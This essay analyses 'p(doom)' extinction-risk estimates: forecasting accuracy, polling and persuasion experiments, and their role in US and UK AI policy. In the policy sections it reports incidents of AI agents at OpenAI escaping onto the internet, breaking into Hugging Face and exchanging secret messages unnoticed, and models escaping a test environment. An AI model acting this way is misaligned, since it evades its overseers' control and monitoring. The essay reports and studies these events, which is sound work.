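The experts gave each outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. The four ratios multiply to about 65, so someone who had trusted both groups equally would now have good reason to prefer the experts on the speed of AI progress. The real advantage is smaller than 65 to 1, because several of the results depended on the same advances in language models. Progress seems to have surprised AI researchers outside the tournament as well. In the 2022 survey, they gave a 50% chance that machines could beat people at every task by 2060. A year later, their date was 2047.

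The experts did worse than the superforecasters on carbon capture. They expected machines to be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts on both AI and carbon capture expected faster change than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate only on AI. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change.

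Participants' accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk, so the more accurate forecasters didn't lean towards either 0.1% or 25%. With only 38 questions, few of them about AI, luck could hide a weak relationship. The next large group of questions closes in 2030. For now, the result favours Narayanan and Kapoor, who doubted that skill at ordinary forecasting carries over to forecasting extinction. Fast AI progress is also only indirect evidence in the dispute, because the sceptics in the later collaboration already expected powerful AI by 2100. It counts mainly against their belief that AI would then take centuries to displace humans.

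### Disagreement, wording and noise

Noise probably explains much of the difference between one researcher who says 2% and another who says 8%. But it can't explain why the medians for both questions AI Impacts asked in 2022 were the same a year later, or why the estimates of two groups of eleven people still differed by more than a factor of 100 after eight weeks.

Wording is a more serious problem, because it affects the level of everybody's answers. A change in wording doubled the median among researchers, and nobody knows how the experts' 3% would change if they were shown a list of rare events. Some of the gap between experts and superforecasters may also have little to do with AI. In figures quoted under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, the median estimate of the risk of extinction from nuclear war by 2100 was 0.55% among specialists and 0.074% among superforecasters,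 a ratio of about seven. The ratio for AI is about eight. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear weapons and pandemics. They may think the world is more fragile, or they may just use small percentages differently.

The remaining disagreement seems to be a real one about how the world works, and it accounts for the largest part of the gap between the most careful participants. We can therefore learn quite a lot from their estimates about how they think the world works, but very little about who is right. The estimates do give some support for ranking AI above nuclear war as an extinction risk. The typical superforecaster thought AI about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction, and the ratio between the specialists' medians was nearly the same.

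The estimates are also weak evidence that the risk isn't minute. Even the sceptics, whom the organisers chose for their scepticism, gave a final median of 0.12%, which is 12,000 times Price's crude limit of one in ten million. The evidence would be stronger if someone had checked that superforecasters can tell 0.1% from one in a million when they think about AI. The remaining uncertainty is too large for some decisions. In Jones's model, 0.12% is below the level at which safety spending is worthwhile, and 20% is far above it. Several sceptics didn't think their low numbers justified doing less. One wrote that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity and a 25% chance are both "too damn high" and should lead to the same policy.

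## Whether a number changes what the public thinks

If most people reason like that sceptic, it makes little difference to public opinion whether a researcher says 1% or 25%. Kent hoped that odds would inform readers better than words. Gold fears that a percentage from a laboratory misleads people, and King thinks it makes a strange claim sound stranger. People may also hear the figure and forget it.

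We can't tell from the events of September 2026 whether a number changes public opinion, because readers saw a warning of extinction, Coxon's argument about the race and Hubinger's percentage all at once. Researchers have tested the effects of extinction warnings and of arguments supporting them, but we can't infer the effect of a number from either.

### Extinction as a message

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested extinction as a theme for campaigners. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans short messages about AI, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each respondent saw fifteen sets of four messages and chose the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall,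 and last or second to last in most demographic groups.

This method only ranks messages against each other. A warning about extinction could affect people a good deal and still come last if the other messages affected them more. Three messages are also too few to represent a theme reliably. One unpopular message, about an AI therapist, lowered the result for the whole mental health theme, and a clumsy sentence about extinction could have done the same for its theme. The messages differed in theme and style, and the researchers did not compare versions of the same message with and without a probability.

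Two of the four researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which aims to mobilise the public on AI risk, and another works for the campaign agency Blue State. The researchers take extinction seriously, so they had no reason to want a warning about it to fail. But they argue for campaigning on everyday harms before they describe the test, so they did have a strategy to support. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death and struggle to care about dangers unlike anything they have experienced, but admit to having no direct experimental evidence of this for AI.

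A warning can change opinion, at least for a few minutes. A master's student at Oxford randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to read one of three articles about catastrophic AI risk, one fearful, one hopeful, and one that moved from fear to hope. Among those who read the fearful article, 9% rated the existential risk "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group. Readers found that article less credible, which partly offset the effect of the fear. All three articles raised support for regulation, by amounts too similar to tell apart. The student used only one article for each tone and tested many outcomes, so some of the differences may not be due to fear or hope. Lightspeed Grants, which supports work on existential risk, funded the study.

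Almost any story about harm from AI may make readers more worried. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a study in which 1,794 people in three countries each read one of several such stories, and concern rose whichever one they read. So if people are more worried after reading an article that contains a p(doom), we can't assume that the p(doom) worried them.

### An evening at Harvard

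The Harvard study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), tested how an argument affected the views of the audience at a book event in March 2026. Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then put questions and counterarguments to him for 35 minutes, and the audience asked its own. Before and after the event, people estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies proceeded largely unimpeded.

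About 180 people came, and 89 completed both surveys. They chose from seven ranges, and their median answer rose from "40–60%" to "60–80%". The midpoints of those ranges are 50% and 70%, so someone who moved from 59% to 61% would count as having moved 20 points. The average rose by only about 6 points, and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times.

| How much people had heard about the topic | Moved up | No change | Moved down | Average change |
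|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 9 | 6 | 0 | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 12 | 16 | 3 | +10 points |
| A great deal | 7 | 24 | 1 | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 0 | 8 | 2 | −4 points |

One more person had heard nothing about it, and raised their estimate. The groups gave similar estimates beforehand, so the newcomers didn't raise theirs more just because they started lower. They may have learned something that the others already knew, or they may have been easier to sway. Only two experts lowered their estimates, which is too few to show that experts became less worried.

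This audience was very unlike the public. People had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and 93% of them already agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of voters in a 2023 national poll. The study had no comparison group, and people who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree, even in an anonymous poll. Soares, who is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, also helped to measure the effect of his own talk. The study suggests that an hour of argument can change the views of interested newcomers, but it doesn't show how a percentage in a headline affects everyone else.

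### Ten arguments and a control

Written arguments had much less effect in four AI Impacts polls of about 570 Americans in total, described in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. Participants estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven short texts, and estimated it again. In the main poll of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. The average rose by about 1.3 points. If the texts had no effect and people who changed their estimate were equally likely to raise or lower it, a gap this large between the two groups would still occur about 6% of the time.

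One of the eleven texts was a control, which argued only that AI might contribute a lot to making music. Participants rated it the third most compelling argument that AI might threaten humanity. This makes the ratings hard to take seriously and suggests that some participants weren't reading carefully.

In the first small poll, each argument came with counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their estimates while 7 raised them. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, estimates tended to rise. A newspaper that prints a sceptic's reply below a warning may therefore leave its readers less worried than before.

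Some other researchers have counted a message as effective for every reader whose estimate rose. By that standard, the texts worked on a fifth of readers, but nearly as many lowered their estimates. AI Impacts calls its polls "small and scrappy" and did not check them carefully for errors. About 45 people read each text, so the ranking of the arguments could easily change if the polls were repeated.

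### A number that may have lowered estimates

An argument from expert opinion, the text most like a p(doom) headline, was the least effective of the eleven at raising estimates. According to a commenter, it included the claim that experts put "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" on human extinction. Before reading anything, poll participants had given a median estimate of 11% and an average of 24%. The commenter suspects that people moved towards the experts' number, which for most meant lowering their estimates.

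If that is right, the same p(doom) could alarm some people and reassure others. In June 2023, Rethink Priorities, a think tank with close ties to effective altruism, asked Americans for the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100. It estimated a median of 15% and an average of 26% for the whole population, although the most common answer was about 1%. Hubinger's "more than 10%" should shock someone who believed 1% but might mildly comfort someone who believed 40%. The deadline also matters, because a 15% risk spread evenly over the rest of the century is only about 2% per decade. A careful reader who held the median view should therefore still find Hubinger's estimate high.

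It isn't clear that many people hold such views, though. Two months earlier, when the think tank offered answers in words instead of percentages, about two-thirds of people called extinction by AI "not at all likely". In June, only about 13% would have answered exactly zero. The two questions had different deadlines, but it is hard to believe that so many people went from "not at all likely" to 15% in seven weeks. Many of them probably had no percentage in mind until somebody asked for one.

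The poor result for the expert text may also be due to chance or to readers' distrust of experts. AI Impacts published its data, so someone could check whether people who started below 5% tended to raise their estimates and those who started above it tended to lower theirs.

### What people hear in "10%"

Studies on other subjects show that people often misread probabilities. In a survey published in 2005, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues asked pedestrians in five cities what "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" means. New York was the only city where most people chose the meteorologists' meaning, which is that when conditions are like today's, it rains the next day about three times in ten. In Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin and Milan, the most common answer was that it would rain for 30% of the time, and the second most common was that it would rain over 30% of the area. People given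 a percentage for a single event have to guess what it is a percentage of. Some readers might similarly take a 10% chance that AI kills everyone to mean that AI will kill a tenth of humanity.

Replacing numbers with words can mislead readers. David Budescu and colleagues asked people in 24 countries what probabilities they thought the IPCC's likelihood terms meant. People typically placed the terms closer to 50% than the panel intended. For example, they took "very unlikely", which the panel uses for probabilities below 10%, to mean a higher probability. They came closer to the intended meaning when the numerical range appeared beside the words. This supports Kent's view that readers need the odds, though it doesn't show that they would act sensibly on them.

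Experts sometimes leave out their uncertainty because they fear that people will stop trusting them. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this in 2020 in five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. They added statements of uncertainty to facts on subjects such as immigration and global warming. People noticed the uncertainty but trusted the numbers and their sources only slightly less, mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words instead of as a numerical range. This suggests that Hubinger could have added a range without losing much trust. But the facts in those experiments were measurable, while Carlsmith's range of 1% to 40% rests only on judgement, so it might reduce trust more.

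Readers may also miss the uncertainty that a speaker expresses. Hubinger qualified the figure with "I personally think", but *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science* (Wright, 2026), which criticises the use of such numbers, reported that Hubinger had "confidently declared" it. This fits Gold's claim about lay readers, but one journalist's reading is very little evidence, and none of the experiments above tested the claim.

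### Opinion before and after the posts

In the spring of 2023, Americans heard warnings about AI, some with numbers and some without. Elsey and Moss (2023) report in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* that in mid-April, 72% worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives. Asked for the most likely cause of human extinction, 42% chose nuclear war and only 4% chose AI. By the June poll, after Hinton's departure from Google and the Center for AI Safety's statement, the share who worried at most a little had fallen only to 68%. Rethink Priorities calculated that a randomly chosen American in June had a 52% chance of being more worried than one in April, where 50% would mean no change. In the same poll, 59% agreed with the Center's statement on extinction, so many people evidently endorsed the warning without worrying much about AI.

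Concern about extinction seems to have declined while p(doom) was becoming better known. In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. The figure was 43% when YouGov (2023) repeated the question that November, and 36% in a late 2024 survey with the same wording, reported in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*. Elsey and Moss point out that "concerned" is ambiguous, because people might mean that they think the event is probable, that it would be terrible, or that it keeps them awake. This ambiguity matters less when comparing answers to the same question over time.

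Between 2023 and September 2026, the share of liberals who were concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. A comparison across three years can't isolate the effect of one week's news. The split also suggests that politics played a part, since conservatives had heard about p(doom) too, and their concern hardly changed.

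The closest thing to a before-and-after test of the September posts is a question about AI in everyday life. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, little changed from March. It also found that 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, but there is no earlier figure to compare this with. The 73% can't be compared with YouGov's 36% either, because it is much easier to agree that AI "could potentially threaten" survival than that it will end the human race.

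Other polls can be misread in the same way. In October 2025, 53% of Americans told YouGov that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). A week after Hubinger's post, Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) gave a figure ten points higher. That difference does not show that the post changed opinion, because someone can fear that AI could end humanity without thinking it likely.

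Some kinds of concern probably did rise that month. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious in a poll from 18 to 21 September. But people had been growing more worried before the posts. Earlier in the year, Gallup (2026) found that 79% expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next decade, up from 73% in 2025, with a 13-point increase among adults under 30. In August, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) also reported growing concern among young adults. Some of September's increase may have been part of the same trend.

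Concern can also rise without a number, as an earlier British poll suggests. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) reported a sudden jump in the share of Britons who named AI among the most likely causes of human extinction. That share had been 5% in 2016. YouGov linked the jump to the release of programs like ChatGPT and to warnings such as the Center for AI Safety's statement, which contained no percentage.

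### How to test the number alone

None of these studies kept the warning the same and changed only the number. An experiment could do so by randomly giving people one of six versions of a short news item. Five would describe the same researcher, event and deadline.

| Version | What the item reports |
|---|---|
| No warning | Other news about AI, with no mention of extinction |
| Warning only | A safety researcher says AI could kill all humans within ten years |
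| Words | The researcher says there is a small but serious chance of this |
| Low number | The researcher says there is a 1% chance of this |
| High number | The researcher says there is a 10% chance of this |
| High number with a range | The researcher says 10%, calls it a personal guess, and adds that it could be anywhere from 1% to 40% |

Comparing "warning only" with "high number" would show what the percentage adds. If 1% and 10% had the same effect, people would be responding to the presence of a number and ignoring its size. The last two versions would show whether admitting uncertainty reduces trust in the researcher.

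Afterwards, participants would say how worried they were, how much they trusted the researcher, and whether they thought the figure came from measurement or judgement, which would test Gold's claim directly. The experimenters could also give them a chance to write to a politician, because people are poor at predicting whether they would do so. They should repeat the questions a month later, since an effect that lasts only a few minutes has little political importance.

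The experiment would need to be larger than those described above. Suppose the warning alone leaves 45% of people worried and the number raises that to 50%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level of significance, each version needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.45 × 0.55 + 0.50 × 0.50) / 0.05² ≈ 1,560 people,

or roughly 9,400 for all six. That is about the size of a large opinion poll, and well within the means of the organisations that already pay for research on AI risk. Most of them want the public to be more worried, so it would be better if somebody with no stake in the answer ran the experiment and published the analysis plan in advance.

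## Whether the number changed policy

A number could change policy without changing public opinion if it reached the right senator or minister. It could put AI catastrophe on the agenda, justify a particular measure, or become a legal limit for companies. P(doom) has had some influence on agendas since 2023. Politicians and companies have relied on it much less to justify the measures they now propose, and the main AI laws don't use it as a standard.

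### "Kind of surreal"

On 6 December 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held a closed forum on doomsday scenarios. He opened it by asking every participant for their p(doom), according to people in the room quoted in Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023). One of them called this "kind of surreal". The answers varied widely, and some people declined to give one. Schumer confirmed that the topic had come up but wouldn't give his own figure.

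Schumer (2023) did not include the question in his prepared remarks, *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, in which he asked for a discussion "in concrete and sober terms" and for better metaphors than fire, electricity and nuclear power. In *Senator Schumer Closing Statement*, Schumer (2023) listed points on which he thought everyone could agree, beginning with AI's capacity for both good and harm. He told reporters that some participants were less alarmed than he had expected, so the exercise may have left him calmer. Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence* reports that Todd Young, another of the hosts, said it would be easy to sort the risk "in a binary fashion" into doomsday level and not doomsday level. A percentage allows for levels in between. But the roadmap that the senators published in May 2024 recommended judging risk by what AI systems can do, and no law followed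 from it.

Lina Khan's p(doom) of 15% had even less visible effect. As chair of the Federal Trade Commission, she could act against monopolies and fraud. Her agency's main AI work in 2024 was an inquiry into the big technology companies' investments in AI start-ups and a set of cases about deceptive claims, neither of which required a p(doom) above zero.

Britain went further that year without relying on a numerical risk estimate. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak quoted the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction in an October 2023 speech and announced a government institute to test advanced models. He also said people didn't need to lose sleep over the danger. The institute, now called the AI Security Institute, still tests leading models before their release.

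### Washington and Westminster in September 2026

Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, gave p(doom) its most prominent political use. The day after Coxon's and Hubinger's posts, he told the talk show *The View* that Elon Musk had put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10% to 20%, and that his own reaction was "Holy crap". TMZ's *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%* (2026) traces the figure to Cruz's podcast in January, when Musk said AI might do this within 5 to 10 years. That Cruz still remembered the number eight months later supports the view that numbers are easy to remember and repeat. But he brought it up on television only after Coxon's warning, which he found "highly disturbing".

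By 12 September Cruz was co-sponsoring a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republican leader John Thune. It would let federal regulators demand safety tests and stop the release of any model that creates a catastrophic risk, for example by helping with biological weapons. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits Coxon's post with bringing the three senators together, and notes that Cruz had earlier tried to stop states from regulating AI and lost by 99 votes to 1. Senators rarely agree on a bill in four days, so the post probably helped an effort already under way. The article also gives most weight to a senior colleague's confirmation of Coxon's account, which he could have given without a percentage.

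Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, wants much stronger measures than Cruz but uses p(doom) less. His Senate speech of 25 February, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), is full of figures. He said that AI and robots could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within a decade, including those of 89% of fast-food workers, and that training a leading model would soon take an octillion calculations. On extinction, he said only that Hinton and other experts had told him there was "a real chance" of humans losing control. Kent wanted to replace such phrases with odds, and Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20% was easy to find. In the Congressional Record (2026) for 22 June, Sanders again called AI an existential threat without saying how likely the threat was, though he gave exact poll results on data centres.

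On 3 September, five days before the posts, Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), no prominent American politician had called for an outright ban before. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also arranged a private briefing for senators on 16 September with Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated a break-in by OpenAI's AI agents. Hinton and Tegmark have both given well-known p(doom)s and may have repeated them at the briefing, but the public can't check.

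In London, too, several initiatives that looked like responses to the posts had started earlier. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister asking what the break-in meant for Britain's safety rules and whether voluntary promises from AI companies were still enough. Her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), contains no probability. On 8 September, the day of Coxon's post, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, but MPs have to give notice of such bills days in advance. Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it, calling superintelligence a "national and international security threat" (Stan, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, 2026). The government declined to back the bill.

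Coxon's resignation had an effect at Westminster. Parliament invited Coxon to give evidence, according to *Former Anthropic researcher behind 'AI could kill us' warning* (Koopman, 2026). *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (UK Parliament, 2026) reports that the Commons business committee cited whistleblowers, "safety expert resignations" and warnings from security officials when it opened an inquiry in October. The witness list in *AI adoption, safety and governance* (UK Parliament, 2026) doesn't include Coxon but does include Geoffrey Irving, whose 50% estimate is in Wikipedia's table, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who in 2024 put the chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity at 70%.

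The committee invited witnesses with a great deal to say about p(doom). Yet the questions for AI companies that it published beforehand, in UK Parliament's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026), were about whether safety tests should be compulsory, whether firms would accept a duty to report incidents, and what would prevent a race to the bottom. A minister can act on the answers to those questions. On 30 November an MP asked whether ministers had discussed with Washington a possible power to halt AI development. The reply three days later, in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), mentioned "four key guardrails", testing and Britain's coming presidency of the G20 but, like the committee's questions, gave no odds.

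### Incidents and capabilities as reasons

Politicians might rely on a probability without stating it, so the reasons they gave also matter. When Sanders announced his proposed ban, he argued mainly from things that had already happened. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a release from the senator's office, describes how more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet on their own and sent each other tens of thousands of secret messages. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The release also cites promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to pause if their technology outgrew their safeguards. Readers can check both claims without having an opinion about extinction.

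However, incidents alone can't justify a permanent ban. Agents that break into a website show that a company has poor control of its systems, but the case for banning superintelligence also depends on the belief that a more capable system could do far worse. Sanders addressed that belief in a Senate speech reported by Giella (2026) in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*. He allowed that the experts' fears might be misplaced, but said he would "rather be safe than sorry". This is a short version of Price's argument, which requires some assurance that the risk isn't tiny but works about as well at 1% as at 25%.

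The employees' letter of July 2026 also followed an incident, in which two OpenAI models reportedly escaped from a test environment, as Lichtenberg recounts. More than 1,100 people at AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" development. People with very different p(doom)s could sign this letter, as they could the 2023 statement.

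Amodei had a p(doom) of his own when he published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September. In *P(doom)*, the programmer Ronacher (2026) describes following Hubinger's 10% to Wikipedia's table, which lists Amodei at 10 to 25%, and from there to the essay. Ronacher found a convincing scenario in it, in which AI systems form persistent botnets, networks of hijacked computers that are hard to shut down. Ronacher doesn't expect AI to cause extinction, but agreed with Amodei's observations and many of his concerns. Ronacher objected to the remedy for two reasons that don't depend on how likely doom is. Amodei wanted outside evaluators such as METR, which Ronacher considers too close to OpenAI and Anthropic, and Ronacher thought the plan would leave a few American firms in charge of a technology built on everyone's data.

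Anthropic also proposed that governments should be able to block the release of models that pose significant catastrophic risks, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Wants Governments to Stop 'Catastrophic' AI Models Before They Are Deployed* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments, place evaluators inside laboratories and let the government stop risky training. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, so that people have time to test it before it speeds up the work. The delay responds to AI's growing ability to do AI research, and its length can't be calculated from a 25% risk.

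If these proposals depended on p(doom), people with higher estimates would ask for stricter measures. Across the whole field they do. Yudkowsky, for example, puts the risk above 95% and wants governments to stop superintelligence altogether. But the pattern does not hold among the most influential people. Amodei's estimate of 25% is higher than the 10 to 20% Cruz quoted, yet he opposes a general pause. Musk, who gave Cruz that range, runs a company that builds the technology. Sanders offers no figure and wants prison sentences of up to 20 years. Their views about competition, China and corporate power seem to matter more than the differences between their probabilities.

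### Hackers, jobs and data centres

By the time Hubinger posted his estimate, the employees had published their letter, Sanders had announced his ban, Onwurah had written to the minister and Sobel's bill was ready. All of this happened within about ten weeks of OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. AI-driven hacking therefore explains the timing of these initiatives better than p(doom) does. The break-in gave legislators a named victim and a failure that OpenAI admitted.

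Fears about jobs and electricity had been building for longer. Sanders spent much more of his February speech on work than on extinction, and he ended it by proposing a halt to new data centres. Axios warned that Americans "were already souring on AI over jobs, power bills and data centers" before they had heard much about extinction. In the summer, the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, one from each party, moved to pause or restrict data centres they had earlier welcomed. In November, voters passed 46 of 47 local measures to restrict them. These are among the firmest policy changes of the year, and a voter can support them without any view on superintelligence.

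Congress has changed much less. Cappelletti (2026) writes in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the Sanders bill "faces long odds", and President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight. In December Sanders was still asking his colleagues to act. So there was no new federal safety law to credit to Hubinger's number.

The September posts did speed things up. They led Cruz to talk about extinction on television and gave a Commons committee resignations to cite. Most of that effect probably came from insiders publicly confirming each other's account, since the committee mentioned the resignations and Cruz quoted a different person's estimate. The number itself had a smaller effect. It gave Cruz a line he could repeat on a talk show and, before that, gave Schumer a question he could use to start a meeting. It may also have influenced private conversations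 between legislators and people in the industry, which leave no public record.

### Deaths, dollars and computing power

The main laws on catastrophic AI risk were all in place before September 2026, and they contain plenty of numbers.

| Law | Whom or what it covers | Harm it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties for developers that have over $500 million in yearly revenue | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident |
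| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | Large developers of the most advanced models | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion of damage, in the bill as first passed; amendments then brought it closer to California's law |
| The EU's AI Act (2024) | General-purpose models, with extra duties for those presumed to pose "systemic risk" because their training took more than 10²⁵ operations | Serious effects on health, safety, rights or society that can spread widely, with no fixed number of deaths |

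An operation here is one step of arithmetic. A regulator can estimate the total from a company's records. For example, 100,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and are usefully busy 40% of the time, will reach California's threshold after

10²⁶ / (100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds,

or about 29 days. They would pass the EU's threshold in under three. Anyone with the same records would get the same answer, which is what Porter thought made numbers useful among people who distrust each other.

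Computing power is a poor measure of danger, since a threshold based on it covers safe large models and misses dangerous small ones. Legislators use it only to decide which developers have extra duties. The threshold of 50 deaths is somewhat arbitrary too, as New York's earlier choice of 100 shows, but a court can count deaths after a disaster. Fifty deaths is also far below anything people mean by doom. The experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute thought it more likely than not that AI would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. Legislators have therefore aimed at disasters that many experts expect and that would leave courts and regulators in place to respond.

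A law based on a stated belief would be much harder to enforce. Suppose it banned the release of any model whose developer put the chance of extinction above 1%. Anthropic could ask an employee more optimistic than Hubinger for the official estimate. If that employee said 0.9%, a prosecutor could not prove that the figure was wrong or even that the employee didn't believe it. Hubinger's post would become evidence against his employer, so researchers would quickly learn not to state a p(doom). The law would then suppress the warnings it relied on, which would be a worse form of reactivity than the law schools' response to their rankings.

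Regulators can still ask companies to consider probability. The EU's act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, and developers who follow the accompanying code of practice estimate both, though they may do so in words. California's law also expresses likelihood in words, covering risks that are "foreseeable and material". An authority can enforce the duty to assess risks, publish a safety plan and follow it.

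A stated belief could also matter under SB 53, which forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that told the public the danger was negligible while its executives privately put it at 25% might violate the law whether or not 25% was right, because the offence would be the deception.

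American law contains one direct request for probabilities, in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022. It required officials to collect expert estimates of catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years, with a separate likelihood for each threat where feasible and credible. The research organisation RAND published the resulting assessment in 2024, which treated AI largely as something that could make other catastrophes worse. The probabilities were meant to inform officials and did not set legal limits for companies.

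### A limit on prediction

Sanders's bill bans capabilities instead of computing power or beliefs. According to Cappelletti, it defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. A court would have to decide which humans and tasks to use for the comparison, and how to test safely whether a system could destroy or disempower humanity. On 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a more measurable limit. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want laboratories to agree on limits, which would change over time, to how far AI may exceed human ability. Laboratories would pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate.

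Their suggested yardstick, which came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity. A language model reads a text piece by piece and gives a probability to each possible next piece, or token. Perplexity summarises how surprised it was by the tokens that actually came next. If it gave them probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N))^(1/N).

If a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8 to four tokens, the product is 1/256 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model's uncertainty equals that of a choice among four equally likely options. A lower perplexity means better prediction, and models that predict text better have generally been more capable at other things too. Unlike a p(doom), perplexity will be the same for any two laboratories that run the same model on the same text.

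Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. Laboratories first train a model to predict text, which directly lowers its perplexity. They then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for succeeding at tasks. This can make it much better at programming or hacking without making it any better at predicting ordinary text. Kaplan warned that a limit on perplexity would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning. They would respond to the limit much as law schools responded to their ranking, and might end up with models that are more dangerous at the same perplexity.

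He also thought perplexity was easy to game. A laboratory could, for example, divide the passage in the example above into two longer tokens. If its model still gave the whole passage a probability of 1/256, the perplexity would rise from 4 to 16, even though the model predicted the passage as well as before. An agreement could prevent this by measuring surprise per character. It would be harder to stop a company from adding training that makes a model worse at predicting the test text but leaves its other skills intact. Training a model to be a helpful chatbot often does this by accident.

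Human ability is also an awkward reference point for such a limit. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people were worse at predicting the next token than even fairly small language models, which nobody considered superintelligent. A perplexity limit would therefore have to be set far beyond human performance, at a level where laboratories expect other abilities to become dangerous. No experiment has established where that level is. Laboratories could measure a model's perplexity precisely, but to choose the limit they would have to judge how likely a better model is to escape their control, which is the kind of estimate Hubinger gave.

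## The Doomsday Clock and published accident odds

Newspapers have printed p(doom)s only since 2023, so their long-term effect on debate is still unknown, but older numbers offer some guidance. Since 1947 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, founded by veterans of the atomic bomb project, has used a drawing of a clock to show how close it thinks the world is to disaster, which midnight represents. Engineers have also published odds of disaster for nuclear reactors and spacecraft, some of them calculated from the failure rates of parts. The Clock has lasted nearly eighty years although nobody can check it. Reviewers and accidents soon exposed faults in the engineers' odds, which made the odds more useful in the long run.

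### "It looked good to my eye"

When the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists changed from a newsletter to a magazine in June 1947, its co-editor asked the artist Martyl Langsdorf for a cover. Langsdorf, whose husband had worked on the bomb, considered the symbol for uranium, but the scientists she listened to talked as if time was short, so she drew the last quarter of a clock face. She put the hands at seven minutes to midnight, the starting point for every later setting, because "it looked good to my eye", as the Bulletin's *Doomsday Clockwork* (2015) quotes her.

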